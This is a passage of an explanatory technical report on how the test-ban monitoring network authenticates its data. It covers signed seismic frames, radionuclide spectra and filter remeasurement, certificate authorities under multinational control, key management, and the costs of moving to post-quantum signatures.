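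Putting it into service took longer. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues wrote in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations* (2000) that correct implementation had been "problematic", partly because operators and manufacturers had lacked detailed specifications from the Secretariat. Suitable equipment was on the market by then.

The same Sandia team helped certify PS47, a seismic station in Nevada. It wrote software that saved every frame in readable form, and used it to test the station's signatures, status flags and data completeness. During practice site visits, the team runs through power failures, restarts and the loss of GPS, and checks that the station stores its data during an outage and sends them afterwards.

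A few years later, when Crawford and Chadwick wrote, only a quarter to a third of the sites in their network were sending signed data.

The early signatures all used the Digital Signature Algorithm with a 1,024-bit public key and a hash function called SHA-1, as the 1999 requirements specified. A signature of this type consists of two 20-byte numbers, so the organisation that Crawford and Chadwick describe reserved 40 bytes for it in each frame. In 2002 Kromer and colleagues retrieved CD-1.1 frames from the American signing device and verified the signatures with the public key the device supplied. They also found a software fault in the procedure for changing keys, and had not yet verified that the device used its signing card securely.

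By 2014 the Sandia slides instead listed ECDSA, which is a version of the Digital Signature Algorithm based on elliptic curves, and the SHA-2 family of hash functions. Elliptic curves give the same security with much shorter public keys. SHA-2 hashes are longer than SHA-1's 160 bits, and by then cryptographers considered SHA-1 too weak for new signatures.

The new signatures can be longer than the old ones. On a 256-bit curve, a common choice, a signature is 64 bytes long. This would add 4 percent to the example channel's 1,600 bytes and would not fit into a fixed 40-byte field, so the change probably required new software at both ends.

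Old equipment can stay in service for a long time. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced an April 2026 course on generating keys and installing certificates. (PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system for issuing and managing certificates.) The course covered digitisers from Güralp, Nanometrics and the American company Kinemetrics, including the Europa-T, whose 40-byte signatures Nanometrics had described 21 years earlier.

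## How are radionuclide measurements and air samples protected?

A radionuclide station takes up to three days to produce data it can sign, whereas a seismic digitiser can sign a recording seconds after the ground moves. The station draws air through a filter, waits for natural radioactivity to fade, and measures the gamma rays from the material the filter has caught. Neither the air nor the filter can carry a digital signature, and at many stations a technician handles the filter before it is measured.

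But the dust on a filter stays radioactive for days or weeks, so a laboratory in another country can measure it again. This is an advantage over a seismic recording, which cannot be repeated because the ground moves only once.

### From air to spectrum

Under the minimum requirements that Coyne and colleagues list, a station pumps 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter for 24 hours. The filter is then left for up to a day. Over a full day, lead-212, a natural radionuclide with a half-life of 10.6 hours, falls to about a fifth of its original level and is less likely to hide weaker signals. A germanium detector then counts the filter's gamma rays by energy for at least 20 hours, producing a gamma spectrum in which each radionuclide has peaks at known energies. The whole cycle must take no more than 72 hours.

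A station must be able to detect 10 to 30 millionths of a becquerel of barium-140, a fission product, in each cubic metre of air. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) At those concentrations, a filter that has sampled 12,000 cubic metres of air holds between 0.12 and 0.36 becquerels, or one decay every three to eight seconds.

At a manual station, an operator changes the filter every day and prepares it for the detector. Automatic stations do this with machines such as the Radionuclide Aerosol Sampler/Analyzer (RASA), which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States designed in the 1990s.

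| Step | Automatic station | Manual station | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect, 24 hours | Machine draws air through the filter | Operator loads the filter, pump draws air | Airflow readings; access to the site |
| Wait, up to 24 hours | Machine holds the filter | Operator removes, presses and stores it | Filter-position sensor, or the operator and a label |
| Measure, at least 20 hours | Machine moves the filter to the detector | Operator places it on the detector | Sensor on the detector's lead shield |
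| Report | Software signs and e-mails the spectrum | Same | Digital signature |
| Store and ship the filter | Staff pack and post it | Same | Labels, seals and custody records |

Automation reduces human intervention and gives uniform results, according to *Engineering Upgrades to the Radionuclide Aerosol Sampler/Analyzer* (2013), although breakdowns and maintenance threaten those benefits. Automation also removes a daily opportunity to swap the filter, but the host's technicians still service the machine.

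Stations send state-of-health data every two to six hours, including airflow, detector temperature and filter position, which can reveal physical problems with the sampling. In *Radionuclide Operational Research & Development*, Miley, Anderson and colleagues describe a test in which a strip of filter ran out while a RASA kept pumping, and the blower motor heated up sharply. Setting limits for automatic alarms is harder. One RASA sent 600 alert e-mails in a single weekend, and the developers then accepted that the limits had to be wide enough to flag only obvious problems. Wider limits presumably make slight interference easier to miss.

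### Signing an e-mail

The station e-mails its spectrum to Vienna and signs the message using S/MIME (Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions), a common standard for secure e-mail. A hardware token signs the message's hash, as at a waveform station, and the software attaches the signature and the station's certificate. S/MIME can also encrypt messages, but Schaad lists encryption as a separate service in a draft of the current standard.

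An S/MIME signature covers a whole message, while a waveform signature covers about ten seconds of one channel. A particulate station sends one gamma spectrum a day, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*. Even with twelve state-of-health messages, the station produces only 13 signatures a day, compared with about 8,640 for a single seismic channel. If one digit of the spectrum is altered, the signature for the whole day's spectrum becomes invalid and the station has to send it again.

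Unlike a waveform frame, an S/MIME message includes its certificate. This is convenient but slightly risky, because a forger can create a key pair, write a certificate in the station's name and sign an invented spectrum, and the signature will verify against that certificate. The recipient therefore has to check that an authority it trusts issued the certificate.

S/MIME does not normally protect an e-mail's outer header, which includes the sender's address and the subject line, so the details that matter have to be inside the signed message. The test-ban format has separate blocks there for the air collection, the measurement and the sample. Analysts expect a spectrum every day, so a gap is obvious, as it was when Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data in 2019.

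The software that receives these e-mails in Vienna verifies each signature and checks lists of revoked certificates, according to the CTBTO tender document *Maintenance and Enhancements for Verification Data and Products Messaging System* (2023). It then stores the message for analysis. It also handles the e-mails from auxiliary seismic stations.

### The 1999 demonstration and what followed

*Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes how Sandia engineers signed the RASA's data messages at the sampler, sent them to a data centre and verified them there. The private key was on a Fortezza card, a tamper-evident token that the US government had developed.

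Commands needed separate treatment because operators controlled the RASA through a graphical program over a network rather than by e-mail. The team authenticated both the data centre's commands and the sampler's replies. One command made the RASA change its key pair, and the data centre then retrieved the new public key. The engineers concluded that radionuclide stations could immediately adopt signing that met the network's guidelines.

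Miley's team had to modify the prototype before it ran reliably, then tested it for several days on two RASAs at Hanford, in Washington State. The mail readers built into Netscape and Internet Explorer, two ordinary web browsers of the time, could verify the signatures, which showed the benefit of using a common standard. But the team tested only self-signed certificates, which a station issues for its own key and any forger could also create.

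The design also had weak points. A separate program on the RASA controlled the card and signed data at the request of other programs, which presumably left the RASA open to the same abuse as a waveform digitiser with altered software. The signing software was a plug-in, and if someone removed it, the RASA automatically reverted to sending unsigned messages. The data centre would have to treat these as failures, as with waveform data.

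The Secretariat has since developed its own station software, RSSI. *Implementation of New Technologies at IMS Radionuclide Particulate Stations* (Nadalut, Plenteda and colleagues, 2017) reports that RSSI supports elliptic-curve signatures and signed commands, and that operators can reach it remotely through a web page. Remote access is useful in Antarctica but gives attackers another way in, so it is important that stations authenticate every remote session, as Sandia National Laboratories' 2014 slides require. The slides also list signed commands for measuring the detector's background or a blank filter. Staff in Vienna can use the results to check whether radioactivity in a spectrum came from the equipment rather than the air.

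The current message format has separate commands for generating a new key pair and starting to use it, which presumably leaves time to certify the new key before it is used. CTBTO's April 2026 course for station operators covered these steps in RSSI too, including how to submit the certificate request.

### Measuring the filter again

If a filter catches fission products from a secret test and the host replaces the spectrum with a clean one before the software signs it, the signature will still be valid. But a laboratory that measures the filter will find the fission products unless they have decayed. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days, so roughly a third of it is left after three weeks.

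Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues report in *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* that 14 of the network's 16 laboratories are certified for particulate samples, and that they analysed 4,587 samples between January 2006 and July 2025, most of them as routine quality checks. Each station typically sends one sample a quarter to one laboratory, which the Secretariat generally picks at random. According to *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme*, by Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues, the Secretariat chooses the sample from the last 20 whose spectra the IDC has released.

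The comparison uses beryllium-7, a natural radionuclide that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Nearly every filter contains enough of it to measure. Nava, Elmgren and colleagues (2017), in *The Radionuclide Network Quality Control Programme*, give the rule that applied at the time. The Secretariat issued a warning or took action if the two results differed by more than 15 percent and by more than three times their combined uncertainty:

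difference ÷ √(station uncertainty² + laboratory uncertainty²) > 3

For example, if the station's spectrum gives 4.0 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre and the laboratory gets 5.0, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, the station is 20 percent low. The difference of 1.0 is about 3.5 times the combined uncertainty of 0.28 (the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties), so this station would get a warning.

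This check makes it risky to send an old, clean spectrum with a new date, because beryllium-7 levels change with the weather and season and the old level probably won't match the filter. A more careful forger would erase only the fission peaks and leave the beryllium-7 peak alone. That spectrum would pass the beryllium comparison, but the laboratory records its own full spectrum and would see the peaks the forger removed.

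It can do so only if it receives that filter. One sample a quarter is about one in 91, so a host that falsifies a single day's spectrum faces roughly a 1 percent chance that the routine programme will select that day's sample. The chance may be even lower, because the Secretariat gives priority to samples in which man-made radionuclides have already been detected, and a successfully falsified spectrum shows none. If seismic stations had detected a suspicious event nearby, the Secretariat could presumably ask for the filters from the following days, since one purpose of laboratory analysis is to settle suspect or irregular results.

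Level 5, the IDC's highest category, is for samples with several products of fission or neutron activation. When a sample is placed in this category, the station cuts the filter in two. One half goes to the nearest laboratory and the other to a laboratory chosen at random. The laboratory results would quickly expose a false alarm that someone had created by editing the spectrum.

Choosing the laboratory at random matters because the nearest one may be in the host's own country, and some belong to the nuclear weapons establishment. Russia's defence ministry runs the Russian laboratory, and AWE, which builds British warheads, runs the British one. The host may also exclude up to a quarter of the certified laboratories, currently three of the 14, so it can keep a sample from a particular rival but can't choose which laboratory receives it.

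Laboratory and station results disagree fairly often without any sign of cheating. Of the 483 routine samples that laboratories analysed in 2023 and 2024, 8.2 percent did not agree with the station's result and another 5.2 percent were questionable. At one station the results were 18 to 19 percent too low until experts recalibrated the detector. Nava and colleagues had earlier found large, systematic differences in about 30 percent of RASA samples and could not yet explain them. Nizamska's team describes the overall agreement as good, including for high-priority samples, but only about half of the 15 high-priority samples agreed and a third did not. They suggest the radioactivity may be unevenly spread across a filter, so that its two halves differ. A modest discrepancy is therefore weak evidence that a host cheated. A strong fission peak that appears in the laboratory's spectrum but not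 in the station's would be much harder to explain.

### The filter's journey

Someone must pack the filter and post it to the laboratory. The message format includes a command for a station to send a sample, replies reporting whether it has done so, and an acknowledgement of receipt. Signatures on these messages prove who made each statement, but not that the filter in the parcel is the one from the detector. To establish that, the laboratory depends on the operator, the label or barcode, the seal and the custody record, all of which are initially under the host's control.

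Samples also fail to reach laboratories for ordinary reasons. In 2023 and 2024 the Secretariat cancelled the analysis of 46 samples, about one for every ten that laboratories analysed. Some were lost or returned by customs, some stations had no postal service, and some had sent the wrong sample. A host that wanted to get rid of a filter could use any of these problems as an excuse. Losing a Level 5 sample would look much more suspicious than losing a routine one. A host that switched the filter would need a substitute with a believable amount of beryllium-7.

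### When the wrong air reaches the filter

A laboratory can tell what is on a filter but not where the air came from. If the host secretly exposed a second filter at a clean site on the same day, measured it at the station and later shipped it, the spectrum would have a valid signature and match the laboratory's result.

Cruder methods of tampering are riskier for the cheater. An extra filter in front of the air intake would catch the fission products, but it would also catch beryllium-7, because both travel on dust, and analysts might notice the unusually low beryllium-7. Comparing the station's result with the laboratory's would not reveal the tampering, because both come from the same filter and rely on the station's figure for the volume of air. If half the air bypassed the filter, both results would be half the true concentration, so they would still agree.

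Remeasurement can't rule out planted evidence either. A fraction of a becquerel of barium-140 is detectable, and a laboratory would correctly confirm that it was there. The proportions of different radionuclides might show that the material was too old or had come from a reactor, but a well-equipped state could try to reproduce the expected proportions. The station relies on guards, locked doors and intrusion sensors to protect against all of these methods.

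### Noble gases

Xenon is more likely than dust to leak out of an underground test, and 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations are due to measure it. Coyne and colleagues describe three automatic systems that separate xenon from at least ten cubic metres of air, measure four radioactive forms of it, and e-mail one or two spectra a day.

The system also measures how much stable xenon it has collected. Air contains 0.087 parts per million of xenon, so ten cubic metres hold a little under one cubic centimetre. The measurement shows how much air the system processed, which is a better check on volume than a particulate station has. It does not show where the air came from, because the proportion of xenon is the same everywhere.

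Gas samples are harder to remeasure because they decay sooner. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so about a quarter is left after ten days. Xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours and is practically gone after five days. Only five laboratories are certified for noble gases, and they analysed 149 samples between January 2019 and July 2025.

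## Who controls the keys when states do not trust one another?

The signature checks described so far work only if the analyst has the right public key for the station. An attacker who got the data centre in Vienna to accept a false key could sign fake recordings, and they would pass every check.

### Certificates and the authority behind them

A certificate is a short file that links a public key to a station. It contains the station's name and public key, a serial number, the dates between which it is valid, and the name of the certificate authority that issued it. The authority signs the file with its own private key. An analyst who has the authority's public key can check the certificate and then use the station key inside it. The analyst therefore needs only that one public key to check the keys of the whole network.

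When the authority has to cancel a certificate early, for example because someone has stolen the private key, it adds the certificate's serial number to a revocation list, which is a signed list of certificates that nobody should accept any longer. In the test-ban network, the IDC and the national data centres fetch station certificates from an online directory, according to Sandia National Laboratories.

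Under this arrangement, whoever runs the authority could make a key pair, certify it in the name of a station in another country, and sign any recording they liked. A company or an army can have one trusted office run the authority, but the test-ban states have no office that all of them trust.

### A case study that names no organisation

Crawford and Chadwick describe how engineers handled this problem in a system "operated by mutually distrusting parties". They do not name the organisation, but say that it collects environmental data about contaminants that could harm a country's neighbours. Crawford's background strongly suggests that it was the test-ban organisation. S&P Global's staff profile, *Scott Crawford*, lists Crawford as the first information security officer of the IDC in Vienna, with a master's degree from the University of Salford, where Chadwick worked. RSA Conference's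 speaker biography, *Scott Crawford*, links Crawford to Enterprise Management Associates, the employer given on the paper.

The technology also matches. The sensors sample the air and pick up vibrations in the earth and the oceans. The organisation bought its certificate software from the British company Baltimore Technologies, which sold a product called UniCERT (Help Net Security, *Baltimore Technologies Introduces UniCERT 5.0*, 2002). In 2026 the CTBTO still had UniCERT certificates to migrate. The paper is undated but cites nothing later than July 2003, so some details may differ from present practice.

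The project started in early 1999. None of the participating countries would let the organisation speak for it on whether data were genuine. The designers therefore adopted an overriding rule that no single person should be responsible for any part of installing or running the system on which trust depended.

### Dividing a key among several people

Craft had already proposed managing test-ban keys with the kind of methods commercial systems use to distribute trust. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation looked at banks, which also must rely on messages from competitors. Eight American and European financial institutions had founded a company called Identrus in April 1999 so that they and their customers could trust one another's electronic transactions. One of the participants, CertCo, had worked with IBM on threshold cryptography, which divides a private key among *n* people so that any *m*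 of them can sign together without revealing their parts.

The toy station key from earlier, 7, shows how people can sign without putting the key back together. Split it into 2, 1 and 4, and give one part to each of three officers. To sign the hash 8, each officer raises 8 to the power of their own part and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

- 8² leaves 31
- 8¹ leaves 8
- 8⁴ leaves 4

Multiplying the three results gives 992, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. This is the same signature the whole key produced. In this simple version, all three officers have to take part. Real schemes divide the key in a more elaborate way so that, for example, any three of five officers can produce the signature.

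The organisation first considered using threshold cryptography at the stations, but found that it would complicate operations too much. A station signs every ten seconds, so the holders of the key parts would presumably have needed devices that were always connected. The organisation then considered using threshold cryptography only for the certificate authority, which signs far less often.

Crawford and Chadwick give two reasons why that failed too. A 1996 analysis by Langford had found weaknesses in some existing schemes. A few colluding participants could obtain a forged signature without the others' knowledge, which could reduce the real threshold to two people whatever the intended number. A dishonest participant could also influence the creation of the key in a way that revealed all of it. Langford concluded that schemes with no trusted centre to generate the key were more complicated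 and so easier to manipulate, but these states had no centre they all trusted.

The other reason was that the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) had no practical threshold version. Each DSA signature needs a fresh secret number, and the officers would have had to create one jointly without any of them learning it. The organisation briefly considered threshold certificates for ordinary DSA station keys, but did not want to run two kinds of algorithm. Cryptographers have since developed practical threshold schemes for elliptic-curve signatures, so a designer today might decide differently.

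### Three officers out of five

The organisation kept the *m*-of-*n* rule but enforced it through procedure instead of mathematics. In Baltimore's system, officers called registration authority operators examine each certificate request. The organisation required several of them to approve a request before the software passed it to the certificate authority.

Suppose three of five officers, each from a different country, must approve a key before it is certified. Two officers who want to certify a false key must persuade a third. If the same two refuse to approve a genuine key from a rival's station, the other three can still approve it. In general, when *m* of *n* officers must approve, it takes *m* dishonest officers to certify a false key and *n* − *m* + 1 to block a genuine one, which is also three here.

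Raising *m*, the number of approvals required, makes it harder to certify a false key but easier to block a valid one. If all five officers had to approve, no four could certify a false key, but any one could keep a station's data unverified indefinitely. If one approval were enough, any officer could certify a false key, though none could block a certificate alone. Crawford and Chadwick do not give the numbers their organisation chose, but they write that it kept the threshold as low as was practical without leaving the system at the mercy of individual operators.

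Unlike threshold cryptography, the procedural rule leaves the authority with a single complete private key, and the officers control only normal access to it. Someone who stole the key, or altered the software that counts approvals, could issue certificates without any officer's consent. The designers therefore required more than one person to be present at critical equipment, used smartcards and other tokens to unlock it, and planned to spread backup copies of key material across several places. They could inspect the source code of open-source components such as OpenSSL, and some contractors placed their own code in escrow so that the organisation could review it if necessary.

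The rule also sets the number of officers but not how independent they must be. Three officials from close allies, or three employees who depend on the same manager, could satisfy it while giving a distrustful state little assurance.

### How a station gets its key

The officers in Vienna cannot see the station, so they need evidence that the key they are approving came from the right device. In Crawford and Chadwick's design, people at the site provide this evidence.

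A team of operators generates the key pair at the station when the station is ready to start signing. If the team is satisfied with the process, it sends the public key to the key management centre in messages that the on-site observers sign with their own keys. The officers check these signatures against the observers' certificates and confirm that the observers were at the site. Once enough officers approve, the authority issues the certificate and publishes it in the directory.

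A certificate request normally includes a signature made with the new private key. The signature shows that the sender holds that key, which stops people from claiming someone else's public key as their own. Some underground and underwater equipment could not produce a request in the standard format, so the observers had to copy the raw public key from the device and vouch for it themselves. The engineers adapted the certificate software to accept keys submitted this way, and laboratory tests succeeded.

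The observers matter even where the equipment can produce a standard certificate request. A dishonest technician could generate a key pair on a laptop, keep a copy of the private key, and submit a valid certificate request for the public key. The request would show that the technician had the private key, but not that the key was held only in the station's token. Someone has to watch the token generate the key, or there has to be some other proof that it did.

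### Replacing and revoking keys

The organisation set the minimum life of a key at five years, partly because it hoped better technology would exist by the time the first keys expired. The procedure for replacing them was still preliminary when Crawford and Chadwick wrote.

On receiving a signed command, the station would generate a new key pair and countersign the new certificate request with its current key. This links the new key to one the officers have already accepted, so observers need not travel to the site again. The station would keep signing with the old key until the new certificate was ready. Equipment that could not store two key pairs would have to switch at once, and nobody could verify its data until the authority issued the certificate. A ten-day wait would leave 86,400 ten-second blocks per channel unverified.

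Countersigning works for routine key replacement but is unsafe after a key is stolen, because the thief can also countersign a request for a key of their choosing. Observers would then presumably have to visit the station and start again.

Even after a stolen key is revoked, older data signed with it is harder to trust. If someone stole a key on 1 June, recordings signed in May should still be valid. But the thief can put a May date on a forged recording and sign it, and the signature will not show when it was made. Here too, the best evidence that a recording is genuine is a copy that Vienna or another state received before the theft.

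The power to revoke certificates can also be abused. An official who could revoke a certificate alone could make a station's data fail verification just when the data incriminated a friendly government. Crawford and Chadwick describe the *m*-of-*n* rule only for issuing certificates, but the same reasoning suggests applying it to revocation.

### Commands to the station

Keys also protect commands sent to the monitoring stations. Sandia National Laboratories' 2014 slides describe core commands that the Secretariat must authorise, including commands to calibrate a sensor and to manage its keys. According to the slides, these commands must be signed to the same standard as the data.

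A forged command could spoil a recording without invalidating its signature. During a calibration, the equipment feeds a known signal into the sensor, which can obscure real ground movement. An attacker who forged a calibration command at the time of a nuclear test could therefore obscure the test's signal. The status bits would correctly show a calibration, so the loss of data might look like routine maintenance.

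A false order to change keys could be worse, because the station would start signing with a key that nobody had certified, and every check in Vienna would fail. Under Crawford and Chadwick's design, the data would remain "suspended" from authentication until someone went to the site and restored it, which could take a long time for a station in Antarctica.

The station checks each command against the sender's certificate and ignores any command it cannot verify. This requires up-to-date certificates and revocation lists. Some sites could look these up over the network, but others had to rely on stored copies, so an official who had lost the authority to issue commands might still be able to control a station whose revocation list was out of date.

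Crawford and Chadwick point out that an attacker who cut a station's connection to keep it from learning of a revocation would also cut off its data, which Vienna would notice. This argument is weaker if the attacker can block only the revocation list and let the data through. An expiry date on the list would help, because the station could then refuse commands once its copy had expired.

The organisation also wanted to require two or more people to issue the same command, but had not yet implemented this. In the meantime, it limited how many sites any one person could command.

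### What the system demanded of people

When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, a quarter to a third of sites were sending signed data, and authentication worked at those sites. The difficulties they report are mostly human. At least six contractors around the world had helped to specify the components. One of the two, who trained the staff, reports that they found public-key cryptography hard to learn. Crawford and Chadwick also expected that ordinary mistakes might threaten the system more than deliberate attacks.

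Users who felt they understood the system generally thought it worked, although they disliked the laborious procedures, the computing load and the clumsy software. Those who felt they did not understand it tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from interviews by people who had helped to build the system and were still waiting for the results of a proper survey. It is also unclear whether understanding the system made people more satisfied, or whether people who already valued it took more trouble to learn about it.

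Crawford and Chadwick judged the project a qualified success. They concluded that trust in the data depended on many countries taking part, on overlapping networks of sensors, and on the number of people involved in each critical step. All three existed before anyone issued a certificate. In their view, the authentication system "does not enable or distribute trust" independently of these conditions.

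The *m*-of-*n* rule supports this conclusion, since it works only if different states already regard some of the officers as their own. But the conclusion understates what signatures add. Without signatures, a state would have to trust everyone who handled a recording between the sensor and its own analysts, every day for years. Signatures narrow that group to the people who witnessed and certified the key and whoever guards the signing device afterwards. Rival governments can supervise a few witnessed events much more easily than a continuous stream of data.

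Such supervision is expensive. Crawford and Chadwick observe that the builders of comparable systems had mostly been banks and other financial institutions, joined more recently by military coalitions. Their own organisation could draw on national governments and on staff from around the world who wanted it to succeed.

### Today's operators

PKI operators now handle the station keys. States nominate them through their diplomatic missions for training in Vienna. The April 2026 course lasted three days, partly at a technical centre in nearby Seibersdorf, and CTBTO offered to pay for some participants to attend. It began with basic concepts and terminology, then moved to practical work. CTBTO had run a very similar course in March 2025, so operators evidently still need to be taught the basics.

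Operators request certificates through an online portal, and the published course outline does not mention observers from other countries. Observers may still attend when a station receives its first key, but an operator working alone is often someone the host state chose. The treaty organization in Vienna must then trust that the operator used the token and that the token generated the key internally, as the 2014 slides require.

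### If someone can compute the private key

Tokens, witnesses and approvals protect a private key from theft, but not from someone who can calculate it from the public key. With the toy key this is easy. The public divisor, 33, is 3 × 11. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The private key is the number that, when multiplied by the public key, 3, and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Real RSA keys are safe only as long as nobody can factor much larger numbers, and the stations' elliptic-curve keys are safe only as long as a different problem remains hard to solve.

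Cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to solve both problems eventually. *PQC for Engineers* (2025), a guide from the IETF, which sets internet standards, explains that post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist attacks by these computers, and warns that switching to them is not straightforward.

The change has become more urgent. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two American AI companies, announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were unaffected because they use different mathematics. They brought forward the migration of their own systems, previously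 several years away, to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster transition.

The December 5 statement names no algorithms or methods, so it does not show whether test-ban signatures are at risk. If they were, the most valuable target would be the certificate authority's private key, because someone who calculated it could certify false keys for every station without the officers' approval.

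Old recordings would be at risk as well. Suppose a station recorded an explosion in 2015 and someone learns to calculate the station's signing key in 2030. That person could replace the recording of the explosion with quiet data, keep the 2015 date, and sign the result. Both versions would then have valid signatures. Even without producing a forgery, the state that carried out the test could point out that anybody might have forged the original.

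Most organisations worry less about forgery than about secrecy. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Authentication*, a blog guide to customer logins, treats forgery as the smaller concern because a login token expires long before anyone could forge it, but it makes an exception for archived signed documents. The test-ban archive is an extreme case of that exception. All member states can read its data, so there is little secrecy to protect, but the data may have to serve as evidence decades later.

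The International Data Centre in Vienna could protect its archive without changing the stations. It could compute a hash of each day's stored data, sign the hash with a post-quantum key, and send it to every national data centre. States with their own copies of the data could check the hash and add their signatures. An attacker who later calculated a station's old key could still sign a false recording, but the recording would not match the hash. The centre would have to sign the hashes before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a new signature proves only that the data existed when it was signed.

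### The cost of larger signatures

Protecting new data is harder. ML-DSA is one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, and its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. A ten-second block from one seismic channel contains only 1,600 bytes of uncompressed samples, so the signature would be about one and a half times as large as the data. The table compares ML-DSA-44 signatures with a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature, for the same sensors and block lengths as before.

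| Sensor | Bytes of samples in a block | Added by a 64-byte signature | Added by a 2,420-byte signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-period seismometer | 1,600 | 4% | 151% |
| Long-period seismometer | 480 | 13% | 504% |
| Hydrophone | 9,600 | 0.7% | 25% |
| Infrasound sensor | 1,200 | 5% | 202% |

The twelve-channel array described earlier makes 112,320 signatures a day. They would take up about 272 megabytes instead of 7, which matters at remote sites that depend on satellite links. The change would hardly affect a radionuclide station, whose 13 daily messages would need about 31 kilobytes of signatures.

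Engineers could reduce the overhead by signing less often. A digitiser might send each ten-second block immediately but sign a list of six 32-byte hashes every minute. The list and its signature would add 2,612 bytes to every 9,600 bytes of samples, or 27 percent. Analysts could start work immediately and verify the data up to a minute later, and the separate hashes would still show which block had been altered. The network would have to change its data format, and many stations would probably need new signing tokens.

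The Secretariat appears to have published no plan for moving station signatures to post-quantum algorithms, but it is replacing the system that issues certificates. CTBTO's tender, *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026), requires a contractor to design and install a new system, transfer the certificates that UniCERT issued, shut down the old system, and respond to incidents around the clock. The public documents do not specify any signature algorithms or whether the work covers station keys, and bidders had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the technical requirements.

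The April draft of the contract required the new system to be ready by 31 October 2026. CTBTO's *Deadline Extension No. 2 and Clarifications No. 2 to RFP 2025-0057/MOGAPI* (2026) later moved the deadline for bids to 15 June and replaced the draft with a revised version, so the October date may have changed. Under the April draft, the contract would run until the end of 2031, and the CTBTO could extend it by up to three years. The new system will therefore probably have to handle post-quantum certificates during its lifetime, even if it starts with current algorithms.

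## How do the data travel from the stations to Vienna?

A signed frame leaves the station over the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI), a private network that the Secretariat oversees and a commercial contractor runs. In May 2025 the network connected 273 sites, along with ten national subnetworks and six links to Antarctica, according to *The Commission's Global Communications Infrastructure IV* (2025), in which CTBTO asked companies how they would build the network's successor.

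Together, the stations send about 32 gigabytes a day to Vienna. That averages 3 megabits a second, less than one high-definition video stream usually needs. Reaching the stations is the hard part, because many are on islands, mountains or ice, with unreliable power and the nearest town hundreds of kilometres away.

### One frame by satellite

A twelve-channel seismic array produces 19,200 bytes of uncompressed data every ten seconds, so sending the data continuously takes about 15 kilobits a second. Stations typically send between 2 and 150 kilobits a second.

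The station's computer passes each frame to a router, which passes it to a dish called a VSAT (very small aperture terminal). For sites on US islands, CTBTO applied to license dishes 2.4 metres across, and four of the applications included an identical back-up dish beside the main one.

The dish sends the frame to a geostationary satellite, which orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator at the rate the Earth turns, so it stays at a fixed point in the sky. The satellite relays the frame to a large ground station, or hub, and a land line carries it to the IDC. CTBTO's *One hundredth satellite earth station installed in International Monitoring System* describes this route for the first version of the network.

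The trip up to the satellite and back down covers at least 71,572 kilometres, which takes a radio signal about 0.24 seconds. A command to the station and its reply therefore take about half a second. The next network must keep this round trip under one second, which allows one satellite hop each way but not two. The delay hardly matters for the recordings, which can take up to five minutes to arrive.

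The IDC then sends data and bulletins to national data centres. It provides GCI links to 70 of them, and some others connect through cloud services. A centre can receive a continuous stream of CD-1.1 frames or fetch recordings through SeedLink, a public standard for seismic data. By the end of 2025 users were fetching 1.8 terabytes a month through SeedLink, three times the 2024 average, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

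Most states thus get other countries' data by way of Vienna. *Reliable Multicast for Continuous Data Transmission for Nuclear Treaty Verification* describes research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory into an alternative, multicast, in which the network copies a frame on the way and delivers it to several centres at once. With multicast, states would not have had to rely on the IDC to pass the data on. The present network instead sends CD-1.1 frames over TCP, the standard internet method for reliable delivery, which connects only two computers at a time.

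### Internet tunnels and Antarctic circuits

Some sites do not need a satellite link. *The Global Communication Infrastructure of the International Monitoring System* (2007) lists leased international lines and virtual private networks as alternatives.

A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted tunnel through the public internet. A router at the station encrypts each packet of data, wraps it in a new packet addressed to Vienna, and sends it over an ordinary internet connection. A router in Vienna removes the wrapping, decrypts the original packet, and rejects it if anyone has changed it on the way. An eavesdropper can see the two addresses and the amount of traffic, but not the contents.

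Antarctica needs special arrangements, partly because geostationary satellites are low on the horizon there and below it at the South Pole. CTBTO counts thirteen monitoring stations on the continent. Their data travel over networks that other institutions run for their own research bases. The US National Science Foundation manages one between Antarctica and Denver, the Australian national data centre runs another to Canberra, and a German institute runs a third to Bremerhaven. The GCI carries the data from those cities to Vienna. CTBTO still has some equipment of its own in Antarctica, and in October 2025 CTBTO (2025) sought a supplier to replace it at three stations.

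### When the data pass through the host's own centre

In the ten national subnetworks, stations send their data to a hub run by the member state, sometimes its national data centre. The hub forwards all the data to Vienna over a secure circuit. The treaty allows data to travel "via appropriate communications nodes" if necessary. This arrangement suits a country that has many stations and its own lines between them.

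Like an array's central computer, the hub cannot alter signed subframes without the change being detected. But if the data are not signed until they reach the hub, the state can alter recordings from every station in the subnetwork in one place.

Even if the data are signed, the hub lets the state control when they reach Vienna. If the hub holds every frame for four minutes, the data still arrive within the five-minute limit, but the state's analysts have four minutes to notice an awkward signal and stop forwarding the data. If the stations had direct links to Vienna, the first seconds of the signal would arrive before anyone could react, and the state would have to interrupt each station separately.

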